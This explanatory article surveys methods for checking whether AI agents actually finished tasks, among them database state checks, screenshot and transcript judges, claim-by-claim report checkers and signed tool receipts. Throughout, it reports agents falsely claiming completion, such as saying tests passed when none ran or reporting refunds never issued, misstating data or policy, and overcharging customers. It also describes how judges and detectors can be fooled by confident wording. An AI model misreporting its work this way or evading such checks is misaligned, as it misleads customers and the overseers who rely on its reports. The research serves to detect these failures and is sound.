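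The telecom tasks in τ²-bench rely on assertions, which are small tests of particular facts, such as whether the customer's phone has service. Barres and colleagues automatically verify that a task counts as solved only after a program has applied every step of the known solution. But assertions cover only the facts they test, so an agent that restored the phone's connection and also changed another customer's plan would pass unless an assertion checked that plan.

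AppWorld's developers also wrote assertions by hand. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps with 101 database tables and about 370,000 rows, so an agent could change many things by accident. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that AppWorld's tests accept different solutions to a task but still detect unintended changes.

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses six simple apps, including a calendar and a shop, and counts a task as complete only when the full state of the apps equals the target state. The researchers rejected testing for one specific change because an agent could pass such a test by buying the requested flight, even if it also sent the customer's credit card details to a third party.

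Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a larger set of tests. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The booking starts with an empty list of special requests and an open support ticket. By the end, the list must contain the guest's preference, and the ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution code. The check uses tools that the agent never sees to compare a hash of the whole database with the hash of the expected one. The agent must also tell the guest that the room is subject to availability. No database field records this, so a second model checks the agent's response for that one point.

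Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 such tasks, drawn from retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65.36% of its runs. It passed at least once on 91.12% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 25.25%. In tests of newer models, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was much more consistent. It passed all 20 runs on 47.53% of the tasks, though its overall pass rate was similar, at 66.50%. Even so, an agent that issued a refund correctly in testing may well fail on the next one, so testing before deployment doesn't replace checking after each action.

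Most failures in Microsoft's runs followed a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. In another 12.1%, averaged across models, a tool call succeeded but changed the wrong record or set the wrong value. The log of such a run shows a successful change, so someone can find the mistake only by comparing the result with what the task required.

### Reading a live machine

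Benchmark developers know the right end state in advance, but someone who asks an agent to record a video on a phone has no annotated database to compare the result with. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to determine what to check and where to look.

After the agent stops, VeriCUA explores the machine to learn where the app keeps its data, then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements. It tests them by reading files, app databases and settings, or by taking a fresh screenshot, and it can use only read-only commands. A requirement counts as met if a read of stored data supports it, and as unmet if two separate reads contradict it. If no requirement is unmet but some remain unsettled, VeriCUA abstains. The agent's statement that it has finished can suggest where to look but can't settle a requirement. In one case, the user wanted one video and the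 agent recorded three clips. Two simpler verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives each method's accuracy, followed by its false positive rate.

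| Tasks | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs where VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 78.4% / 15.4% | 82.4% / 16.9% | 90.5% / 7.7% | 18% |
| Desktop computer | 73.4% / 27.9% | 75.9% / 25.9% | 79.5% / 13.9% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% / 24.8% | 76.9% / 21.7% | 86.4% / 5.4% | 30% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion claims. Abstaining accounts for some of this advantage, because Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a verdict of failure, which can never be a false positive. It doesn't account for all of it, since VeriCUA also recognized more of the successful runs on the phone tasks than the screenshot judge did (87.9% against 69.7%). On the desktop tasks, it recognized slightly fewer (71.3% against 75.0%).

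Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA reach a verdict on more runs. On the phone tasks, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could inspect only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly passed three of the 41 failed runs in each condition. The screen often doesn't show whether a run succeeded, because different states can look the same. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) contains 800 pairs of runs that return to a matching view but differ in underlying state, such as clipboard contents or timers.

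VeriCUA takes about 100 seconds per pass on a phone task, which is acceptable for auditing finished runs but slow for a customer waiting in a chat. It also drafts its requirements after the agent has acted. Zhang and colleagues instead had a model write the check beforehand from the task description and the starting state, without seeing a correct solution or any attempt at the task. With the model GLM-5.2, the verdicts agreed well with the official ones on 58 τ²-bench tasks (a kappa of 0.79) and less well on 33 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench (0.47). The τ²-bench result is probably optimistic for live use, because the researchers had developed their method on those tasks and the descriptions included the task author's statement of what each one tests, which a real customer's request would not include.

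### Where state checks go wrong

A state check can give the wrong result if its condition is wrong, and even expert-written conditions contain mistakes. SWE-bench tests agents on real software bugs by running each project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening produced a better set of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. The desktop results above contain similar errors. VeriCUA appeared to pass 28 runs that the official check had marked as failures, but about 18 of those runs had actually succeeded.

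Testers can catch some of these mistakes by trying the check on runs whose correct verdict they already know. Zhang and colleagues included runs in which the agent did nothing and copies of runs with the last database change removed. A refund check that passes either kind of run is broken. This test doesn't work when the right outcome is to change nothing, as when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, because an agent that crashes at the start also leaves the database in the correct state.

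Many requests also have more than one acceptable outcome. If a customer doesn't say whether a refund should go to a card or a gift card, two agents may both act correctly but leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues avoided this by rewriting their simulated customers' instructions until only one outcome was possible, but no one can rewrite real customers' requests this way.

Comparing the final database with an expected one can fail an agent for an action the policy permits. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a τ-bench customer with a family emergency who asks to cancel a ticket that the rules do not allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refuses, and after refusing two more forbidden requests it offers a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The customer accepts. The expected database contains no new booking, so the agent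 would have failed if it had made one. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message as the acceptance, before the agent could act. Assertions that ruled out only forbidden changes would have allowed the booking, but the tester would have to think of every forbidden change in advance.

Other effects lie outside the system the program can read, such as the bank's credit to the customer or a card number the agent typed into another website. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that writes their checks to declare such requirements unchecked, so that it doesn't invent a substitute test. A program may also read the right system before a slow change has taken effect.

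### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for runs that leave the database correct but mislead the customer or break policy. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent in each transcript followed the policy in its actions, described the policy correctly, reported data as its tools had returned it, did what it said it was doing, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. A run that passed the benchmark but failed any of these six checks counted as corrupt.

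By this standard, 27–78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Excluding them lowered GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's on the airline tasks from 40% to 9%. On the retail tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 68% to 61% before the exclusion but trailed by 16% to 27% after it. The judge was a language model and, for some runs, was judging its own output, so Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline cases flagged as corrupt by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. This check does little to show whether the judge missed other violations.

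Most of the violations were milder than the cheating that the term suggests. In the airline cases, actions that broke policy made up roughly a quarter to a third of the violations, depending on the model, while misstated rules or data made up 35% to 65%. All violations count equally, so a wrong remark about baggage fees disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized cancellation does.

Some were still serious. Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., when the tool result gave 11 p.m. A customer agreed to pay $69, and Mistral then charged $209. Another customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human agent who would take over. That run passed because the benchmark required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged.

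These corrupt successes passed the state check, unlike the false successes that Advani counted, which failed it. Testers can add some of the missing rules to the condition. For instance, a program could read the message history along with the database and require that the customer agreed to $209 before the agent charged it. A misdescribed policy is harder to test this way because someone has to interpret the agent's wording.

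## Judging success from screenshots and action logs

If a web agent requests a refund on an airline's real website, neither the customer nor the agent's developer can read the airline's database afterwards. VeriCUA, the verifier that Sun and colleagues built to inspect a machine after a run, can read files on the customer's phone but not records on the airline's server. Repeating the request as a check could produce a second refund. That leaves only the recording of the run, which contains screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, the agent's written reasoning and its final message.

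People can review recordings, but this is slow. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 runs. Researchers therefore often give the recording to a second model, called a judge, and ask it whether the agent completed the task. In the simplest version, the judge receives the task, the last few screenshots and the list of actions in one prompt, and answers "success" or "failure".

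Early judges were unreliable. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 web agent runs. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs. The judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

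### How the Universal Verifier works

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate judge from Microsoft Research. It splits the judgment into many small model calls, about 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health, bought on Amazon. The verifier proceeds as follows.

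1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. The rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points. Here the agent must identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as it can without the user's permission to pay.
2. A model scores the criteria once from the action log, without screenshots.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. A magazine page might score 10 for the first criterion and 0 for the third.
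4. For each criterion, it takes the most relevant screenshots and writes down what they show.
5. It compares the rubric's assumptions with this evidence and drops any criterion whose condition never arose.
6. It scores the criteria again using the screenshots, which outrank the agent's words wherever the two conflict. The face-wash agent lost a point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
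7. It searches the run for side effects that the user didn't ask for and the rubric didn't foresee. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a sensor, had also put the sensor in the shopping cart.
8. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, then classifies any errors and locates the step where each occurred.

The rubric has to be written before the model sees the run. In an early version, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the criteria tended to be ones the agent had already met. Early rubrics also contained requirements nobody had stated. For a task about finding a concert in Nashville and songs by the performers, the old rubric deducted points for missing ticket prices and links, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics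 account for roughly half of the verifier's gains in agreement with people.

Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion helps the verifier catch details in the middle of a long run. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%. A judge that looked only at the last few screenshots could easily miss the error.

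### Process and outcome scores

The verifier gives two results. The outcome is a verdict of success or failure on the user's goal. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, given the obstacles it met:

process score = Σ *e*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion *i* and *m*ᵢ is the maximum. Both sums include only the criteria that apply. One agent had to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. It earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a process score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would have dropped out of both sums and the score would have been 9/9.

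Obstacles outside the agent's control don't reduce the process score. Suppose a customer asks a web agent to request a $686 refund on an airline's site. The rubric gives 3 points for finding the refund rules, 5 for submitting the request and 2 for telling the customer what happened. The site requires a password that the agent doesn't have, so the agent reports the login wall and stops. It still earns all 10 points, a process score of 1.0, but the outcome is a failure because nobody has requested the refund.

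If the agent had instead written "your refund has been processed", it would have lost the last 7 points and scored 0.3. The outcome would still be a failure, so in this example only the process score distinguishes an honest report of failure from a false claim of success.

### Agreement with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, with at least two people per run.

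The researchers compared the Universal Verifier with two existing judges. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. Each cell gives the false positive rate, the share of successful runs rejected, and Cohen's kappa for agreement with the human outcome labels.

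| Judge | Model | In-house runs | Browserbase runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 24% / 0.31 | 60% / 12% / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% / 0.43 | 28% / 18% / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 33% / 0.44 | 40% / 12% / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% / 0.33 | 26% / 29% / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% / 0.64 | 8% / 31% / 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier passes very few failed runs but rejects almost a third of successful ones. The in-house results probably overstate its accuracy, because its developers used those runs to refine it over 32 experiments. The published rates also imply that the in-house set contains only about 59 failed runs, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 4% or 5%.

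The verifier influenced the Browserbase labels used in the table. Annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasoning and could change their answers. The table uses the later answers. The verifier agreed with the first answers at a kappa of only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had first accepted. Two annotators judging independently agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on the later answers. The verifier's false positive rate was low even against the first answers, at 5%.

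Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Some were real corrections. One annotator had accepted a run meant to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the filtered list. Other annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish corrections from deference.

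Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, because giving the older judges GPT-5.2 did not close the gap in kappa. But a very low false positive rate also seems to require a strong model. Upgrading the WebVoyager judge cut its false positive rate on the in-house runs from 45% to 10%, while the Universal Verifier wrongly passed 36% of those failures when it ran entirely on GPT-4o. Its overall agreement was still higher with GPT-4o in both, with a kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge.

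The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's apparent ability. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. If the Universal Verifier is too strict, as the annotators' first answers suggest, the true figure may lie in between.

### Judges that read transcripts

Advani reached a much more negative conclusion about model judges. The experiment used about 300 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

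Each judge answered under five conditions: with the full transcript, the transcript without the closing message, the transcript plus a checklist, the transcript without any of the agent's prose, and the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge at separating false successes from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.640 when the closing message was removed from the transcript. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on the full transcript, no better than guessing.

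Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave failed runs failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the run ended with a completion phrase than when it ended with an admission of failure. Some gap is reasonable, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed.

Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Claude's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honestly reported failures to claim success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs.

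The way the runs were selected may also have lowered the judges' AUROC. Every false success in the sample contains a completion phrase, because Advani used those phrases to identify them, but the true successes were not chosen by their wording. Some may be correct refusals, which τ²-bench counts as successes. A judge asked whether the agent completed "the user's task" could reasonably answer no to a correct refusal.

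In AppWorld, the judges received only the agent's sequence of app calls and, in some conditions, the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani suggests that the judges mistook long, complicated sequences for completed work. But this result doesn't show whether the judges could recognize a failure, because all 200 runs in the test had failed (100 were false successes and 100 were honest failures). A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time, and if it gave the same confidence each time, its AUROC would have been 0.5.

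### Simple detectors and how far they transfer

Advani also trained simple detectors. They give each word or pair of words a weight that rises with its frequency in one text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. A standard classifier then learns from labelled runs which weights go with false success. A detector using closing messages reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks absent from its training data. For AppWorld, a detector that treated calls as words reached 0.95. The detectors score a run in about a millisecond, while a judge takes about four seconds.

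The 0.95 is less useful than it looks because it measures how well the detector separates false successes from honest failures, again with no successful runs in the data. Someone monitoring a live agent needs to separate false claims of success from true ones, which the AppWorld detector was not tested on.

The customer-service detector was tested on true successes, but the way the runs were selected may have made its task easier. "Has been" and "successfully" are among its strongest features, and both appear in the phrase list that defined false success. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 strongest features, which barely changed the AUROC (0.940 to 0.939), and by training on everything except the closing message, which still gave 0.924. The detector evidently uses more than the listed phrases. But at least the first test allowed the same tasks in both training and testing, so the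 detector could partly have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

Advani reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect method that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of them. The AUROC figures don't depend on the proportion of false successes, and they still favor the detector.

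The detectors transfer well to new models but poorly to new kinds of work. The customer-service detector averaged 0.91 when tested on a model whose runs it had not seen. Detectors trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest detector's score to 0.83 but lowered the score of a more complex one. A company would therefore need reliable labels for each new service, probably from state checks, before it could use such a detector there.

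Advani's experiments did not train an agent to evade a detector. In the nearest test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, and the detector changed its verdict on 10 of them. By the stated criterion, a changed verdict means that the detector now rated the run a probable false success, which was correct after the rewriting. On that reading, the detector missed the other 40, although Advani counts the 10 changes as the weakness. An agent rewarded for avoiding the flag could probably learn to do so by changing its wording, since the detector never checks whether a claimed refund exists.

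### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies gave their judges different evidence. A screenshot of a website often shows whether an item is in the cart or a form has gone through, while a customer-service judge has to work out the outcome from tool calls and policy rules. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested newer judges on about 3,700 conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. A judge that saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and had to consider whether the agent resolved the task, reached an AUROC of 0.73. A judge that saw only the conversation, and rated it as a satisfied or dissatisfied shopper, scored 0.49. The two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence. The failures also included some that the agent admitted, which are easier to recognize than false claims of success.

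People who rate how a conversation felt are no better at detecting failures. In a smaller sample, Bodhwani and colleagues found that 57.5% of the conversations that human raters found satisfying had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). Customer satisfaction scores would therefore be a poor way to find failures such as missing refunds.

Giving a judge more evidence is not enough if the judge doesn't use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632 in Advani's test even when it was given the expected actions. Most of the prompts in that test asked for an immediate verdict and a confidence score, whereas the Universal Verifier extracts evidence for each criterion before it decides. A better rubric alone may help only a little. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used labelled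 runs to improve a small judge's rubric. In a comparison based on three runs, the judge's false positive rate on τ-bench fell from 17.3% to 11.5%.

Judge models also differed in how often they passed failed runs. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models in *OSReward* with the same prompt, which contained the last five screenshots and the text of the run. GPT-4o passed 31% of the failed runs and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11%. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, many of which human annotators had disagreed about, the rates were 83% and 30%. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common error for every judge they analyzed.

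Their results also support part of Advani's explanation. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the prompt changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing the judge different screenshots changed only 5–7%. But accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without the text, so the text was useful evidence as well as a possible source of error. A majority vote of three strong judges improved accuracy by only about a point, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

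Judges may also favor models from their own developer. Bodhwani and colleagues found that the gap between ratings of Claude agents and other agents was 0.75 points more favorable to Claude agents when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge than when GPT-5.5 was, on a seven-point scale. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, given a simple prompt, wrongly passed 37.5% of failures by its own model family and 10.7% of other agents' failures, but it found no clear sign of favoritism across six judging methods.

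Finally, the two studies defined success differently. Advani relied on the benchmark's automated checks, while CUAVerifierBench relied on people who saw the same recordings as the verifier. If a website displays "refund requested" but stores nothing, the people and the verifier may both pass the run, and the verifier will be scored as correct. People also disagree about what counts as success. An expert on the Microsoft team reviewed 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful and rejected eight.

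Both findings can therefore be right. A careful judge built on a recent model can catch most failures that are visible in a recording of a small web agent, while a single prompt to an older model is poor at telling true claims from false ones in a fluent customer-service transcript. Neither study shows how the Universal Verifier would do on Advani's false successes, which would be a harder test.

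### Choosing training data

Developers also use verifiers to choose which runs to train a new model on, one of the applications that *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) lists. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.4 attempt many web tasks, then trained smaller models to imitate the runs that passed three verifiers. One checked correctness, another checked for wasted steps, and the third checked whether the agent had asked the user before an irreversible action.

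For live websites, a run counts as correct if its process score from the Universal Verifier is at least 0.8. A run that stops at a login wall and reports it can therefore enter the training data, even though its outcome is a failure. This is arguably an advantage, because keeping only successful runs would remove most examples of an agent reporting that it couldn't finish.

A false positive does more harm when accepted runs are used to train a new model than in a one-off evaluation. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning and actions in each accepted run, including the final message. If the verifier accepts a run whose final message reports a refund the agent never requested, the model is trained to make the same false claim. Wrongly rejecting a run only wastes the resources used to produce it. Lù and colleagues therefore chose precision as their main measure.

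Even a fairly low false positive rate can let many bad runs into the training data. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 runs are good. On the Browserbase runs, the verifier's process score passed 20% of bad runs and rejected 29% of good ones. At those rates, it would admit 4,970 good runs and 600 bad ones, so about 11% of the training data would be bad. At the in-house rates of 4% and 24%, the bad share would be about 2%. The real share in Fara-1.5 could differ, because these rates come from a weaker agent and the other two verifiers also remove some runs.

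Awadallah and colleagues also use a rubric judge from the same verifier project to score their models on one benchmark, WebTailBench. If both judges overlook the same kind of error, the models could learn to make it in training, and the benchmark would not reveal it.

For tasks such as sending email, the researchers built six imitation websites whose databases they control. This lets them use state checks, with a model deciding whether the changed rows match the task. They report that the resulting labels have fewer errors than the Universal Verifier's, and they prefer this method whenever they can recreate a task on such a site. Runs from the imitation sites make up 12.8% of the training data, and runs from the web 60%.

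## Checking a written report against logs and signed receipts

A judge's verdict covers a whole run, but a report usually makes several claims and can mix true ones with false ones. For example, an airline agent may correctly report that it rebooked a flight, then report a $686 refund that it never issued. To find the false claim, someone has to compare each claim with a record of the work.

### Matching a claim to its record

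The check has three steps.

1. Split the report into claims that can be true or false separately. "I refunded $686 to your card" contains a refund, an amount and a destination.
2. Find the record that applies to each claim. Yang and colleagues require the evidence to match the claim's object, conditions and state. A refund call for another passenger's booking has the wrong object. A test against a stand-in program has the wrong conditions. A test that ran before the last edit describes an earlier state of the code.
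3. Decide whether the record supports the whole claim or only part of it.

Suppose a software project has three test suites: unit tests for single functions, integration tests for parts working together, and browser tests for the finished website. A coding agent finishes its edits, runs only the unit tests, sees 212 passes and reports "all tests pass". The test record is genuine and later than the last edit, but it supports only the claim that the unit tests pass. The other two suites might also pass, but the agent has no evidence that they would.

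With a different log, the same sentence would get a different verdict.

| What the log contains | Verdict on "all tests pass" |
|---|---|
| All three suites passed after the last edit | Supported |
| Only the unit tests ran, and they passed | Goes beyond the record |
| All three suites passed, then the agent edited the code again | Goes beyond the record |
| The browser tests failed after the last edit | Contradicted |
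| The agent searched the test files but ran no tests | Goes beyond the record |

The last row comes from a real session. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that wrote "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which started a test. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request, but its log showed only that it had inspected an automated test run and read some files.

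A checker can easily overlook when a test was run. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an agent's claim that its work is verified counts as supported only if a relevant test ran after the final change to the code. A correct fix isn't enough, because the agent may have been lucky. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The records in that benchmark contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

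Different kinds of claim also need different records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from the final messages of real coding sessions. About 63% described an action, such as editing a file, which a checker can match to a tool call. Another 32% described an outcome, such as a fixed bug. For these, the checker must find an action that tested the outcome, and the log often contains none. The remaining 5% were claims that the agent had not done something, which hold only if no log entry touches the thing in question.

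Models can be bad at matching a report's claims to a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the claims that simple text matching could not place. In a sample of 99, the model classed 67% as supported by the log, compared with 36% by hand coding. Agreement between the two was low (Cohen's kappa was 0.185), so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

### FaithDetector

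Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, which they built with the newer GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives the complete report and the part of the trajectory before it, but nothing that came afterward, such as the user's objection or the agent's admission. It identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the records and labels it faithful or unfaithful, quoting the evidence. The researchers' taxonomy of unfaithful claims guides it in finding errors such as a real result credited to the wrong version of the software.

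In the baseline, the same model received the same report and trajectory but only one instruction, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Yang and colleagues ran both methods on 419 reports from ordinary coding sessions. After excluding unresolved claims and technical failures, they scored 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports against their own annotations.

The main measure was macro-F1. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of claims belonging to the class that are assigned to it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the more common faithful claims don't dominate it. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

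| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, while the baseline missed two in five. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline didn't.

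The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the taxonomy. The baseline wasn't instructed to go through every claim, and simply asking it to do so might have narrowed the gap. The researchers who designed the detector also made the annotations, so both may contain the same mistakes.

Some of the false alarms occurred because FaithDetector applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. One agent reported that installing a package had generated a file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The annotators accepted the inference, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The annotators' standard seems sensible for a routine file, but a customer would probably prefer the stricter one for a refund.

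### Evidence-first verification

A checker can also misread the log. If it notes that a tool returned $200 when the record shows $250, every verdict that relies on the note may be wrong. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier called Sauron that tests each piece of evidence before any verdict may cite it. Sauron grades a run against a list of criteria, some of which concern the agent's report.

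In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data the agent retrieved.

1. An investigator, which is a language model with read-only tools, searches the final state and the trajectory. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each finding as a short claim with the exact location of its source.
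3. A separate evidence verifier fetches the source. A program compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a second model call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
4. The verifier returns any rejected claim with a reason, and the investigator can correct it.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and a final check accepts it only if the verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the agent has not met the criterion.

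Criteria containing words such as "all", "every" or "none" need evidence that covers the whole set. In the example of the three test suites, "the unit tests passed" would get through step 3 because it is true, but it would not support a verdict that all the tests passed. When Sauron handles eight or more criteria together, a separate model call checks for this kind of gap. A search that returns no matches shows only that the searched text contained none, so to establish that an agent never called the refund tool, a program has to check every recorded tool call.

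Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs. In each pair, they planted a fault, such as a false claim in the final message, in one run and left the other clean. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf, an existing verifier, caught 74% with 7% false alarms when it also received the full trajectory. The difference was especially large for writes that appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Sauron separated these perfectly from the clean runs, while Gandalf flagged the clean runs slightly more often than the faulty ones. The missing $686 refund could be a fault of this kind.

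On a smaller set of criteria, turning off Sauron's evidence check lowered its F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. Removing the trajectory lowered the score by 0.15, so most of the benefit came from reading both the final state and the trajectory. The planted faults don't show how Sauron would do against an agent that had learned to deceive it.

### What a tool receipt contains

All these methods assume that the log is accurate and detailed enough. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. An auditor can tell that the agent called the database but not what it did there. Anyone who can edit a log can also add a record of a refund call that never took place.

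A tool receipt is meant to prevent both problems. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness, which Basu calls the runtime, writes a receipt for every tool call it executes. The receipt for the refund might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier for the receipt |
| tool_name | issue_refund |
| input_hash | A fingerprint of the booking number, amount and card |
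| output_hash | A fingerprint of the tool's full reply |
| result_count | 1 |
| facts | Amount: $686; status: pending |
| timestamp_ms and duration_ms | When the call took place and how long it took |
| signature | A code computed with a secret key |

The runtime computes the signature as

signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a message and a key into a 256-bit code. Changing one character of the message produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly compute the right code without the key. The runtime uses this function to sign receipts with a key it withholds from the model, which receives only the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. If the model writes "refund processed, receipt 4471" about a receipt it invented, it can't produce a valid signature, and the runtime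 will find no such receipt in its store.

The printed formula leaves out result_count and facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the refund amount in the facts field without invalidating the signature. Signing every field would prevent this.

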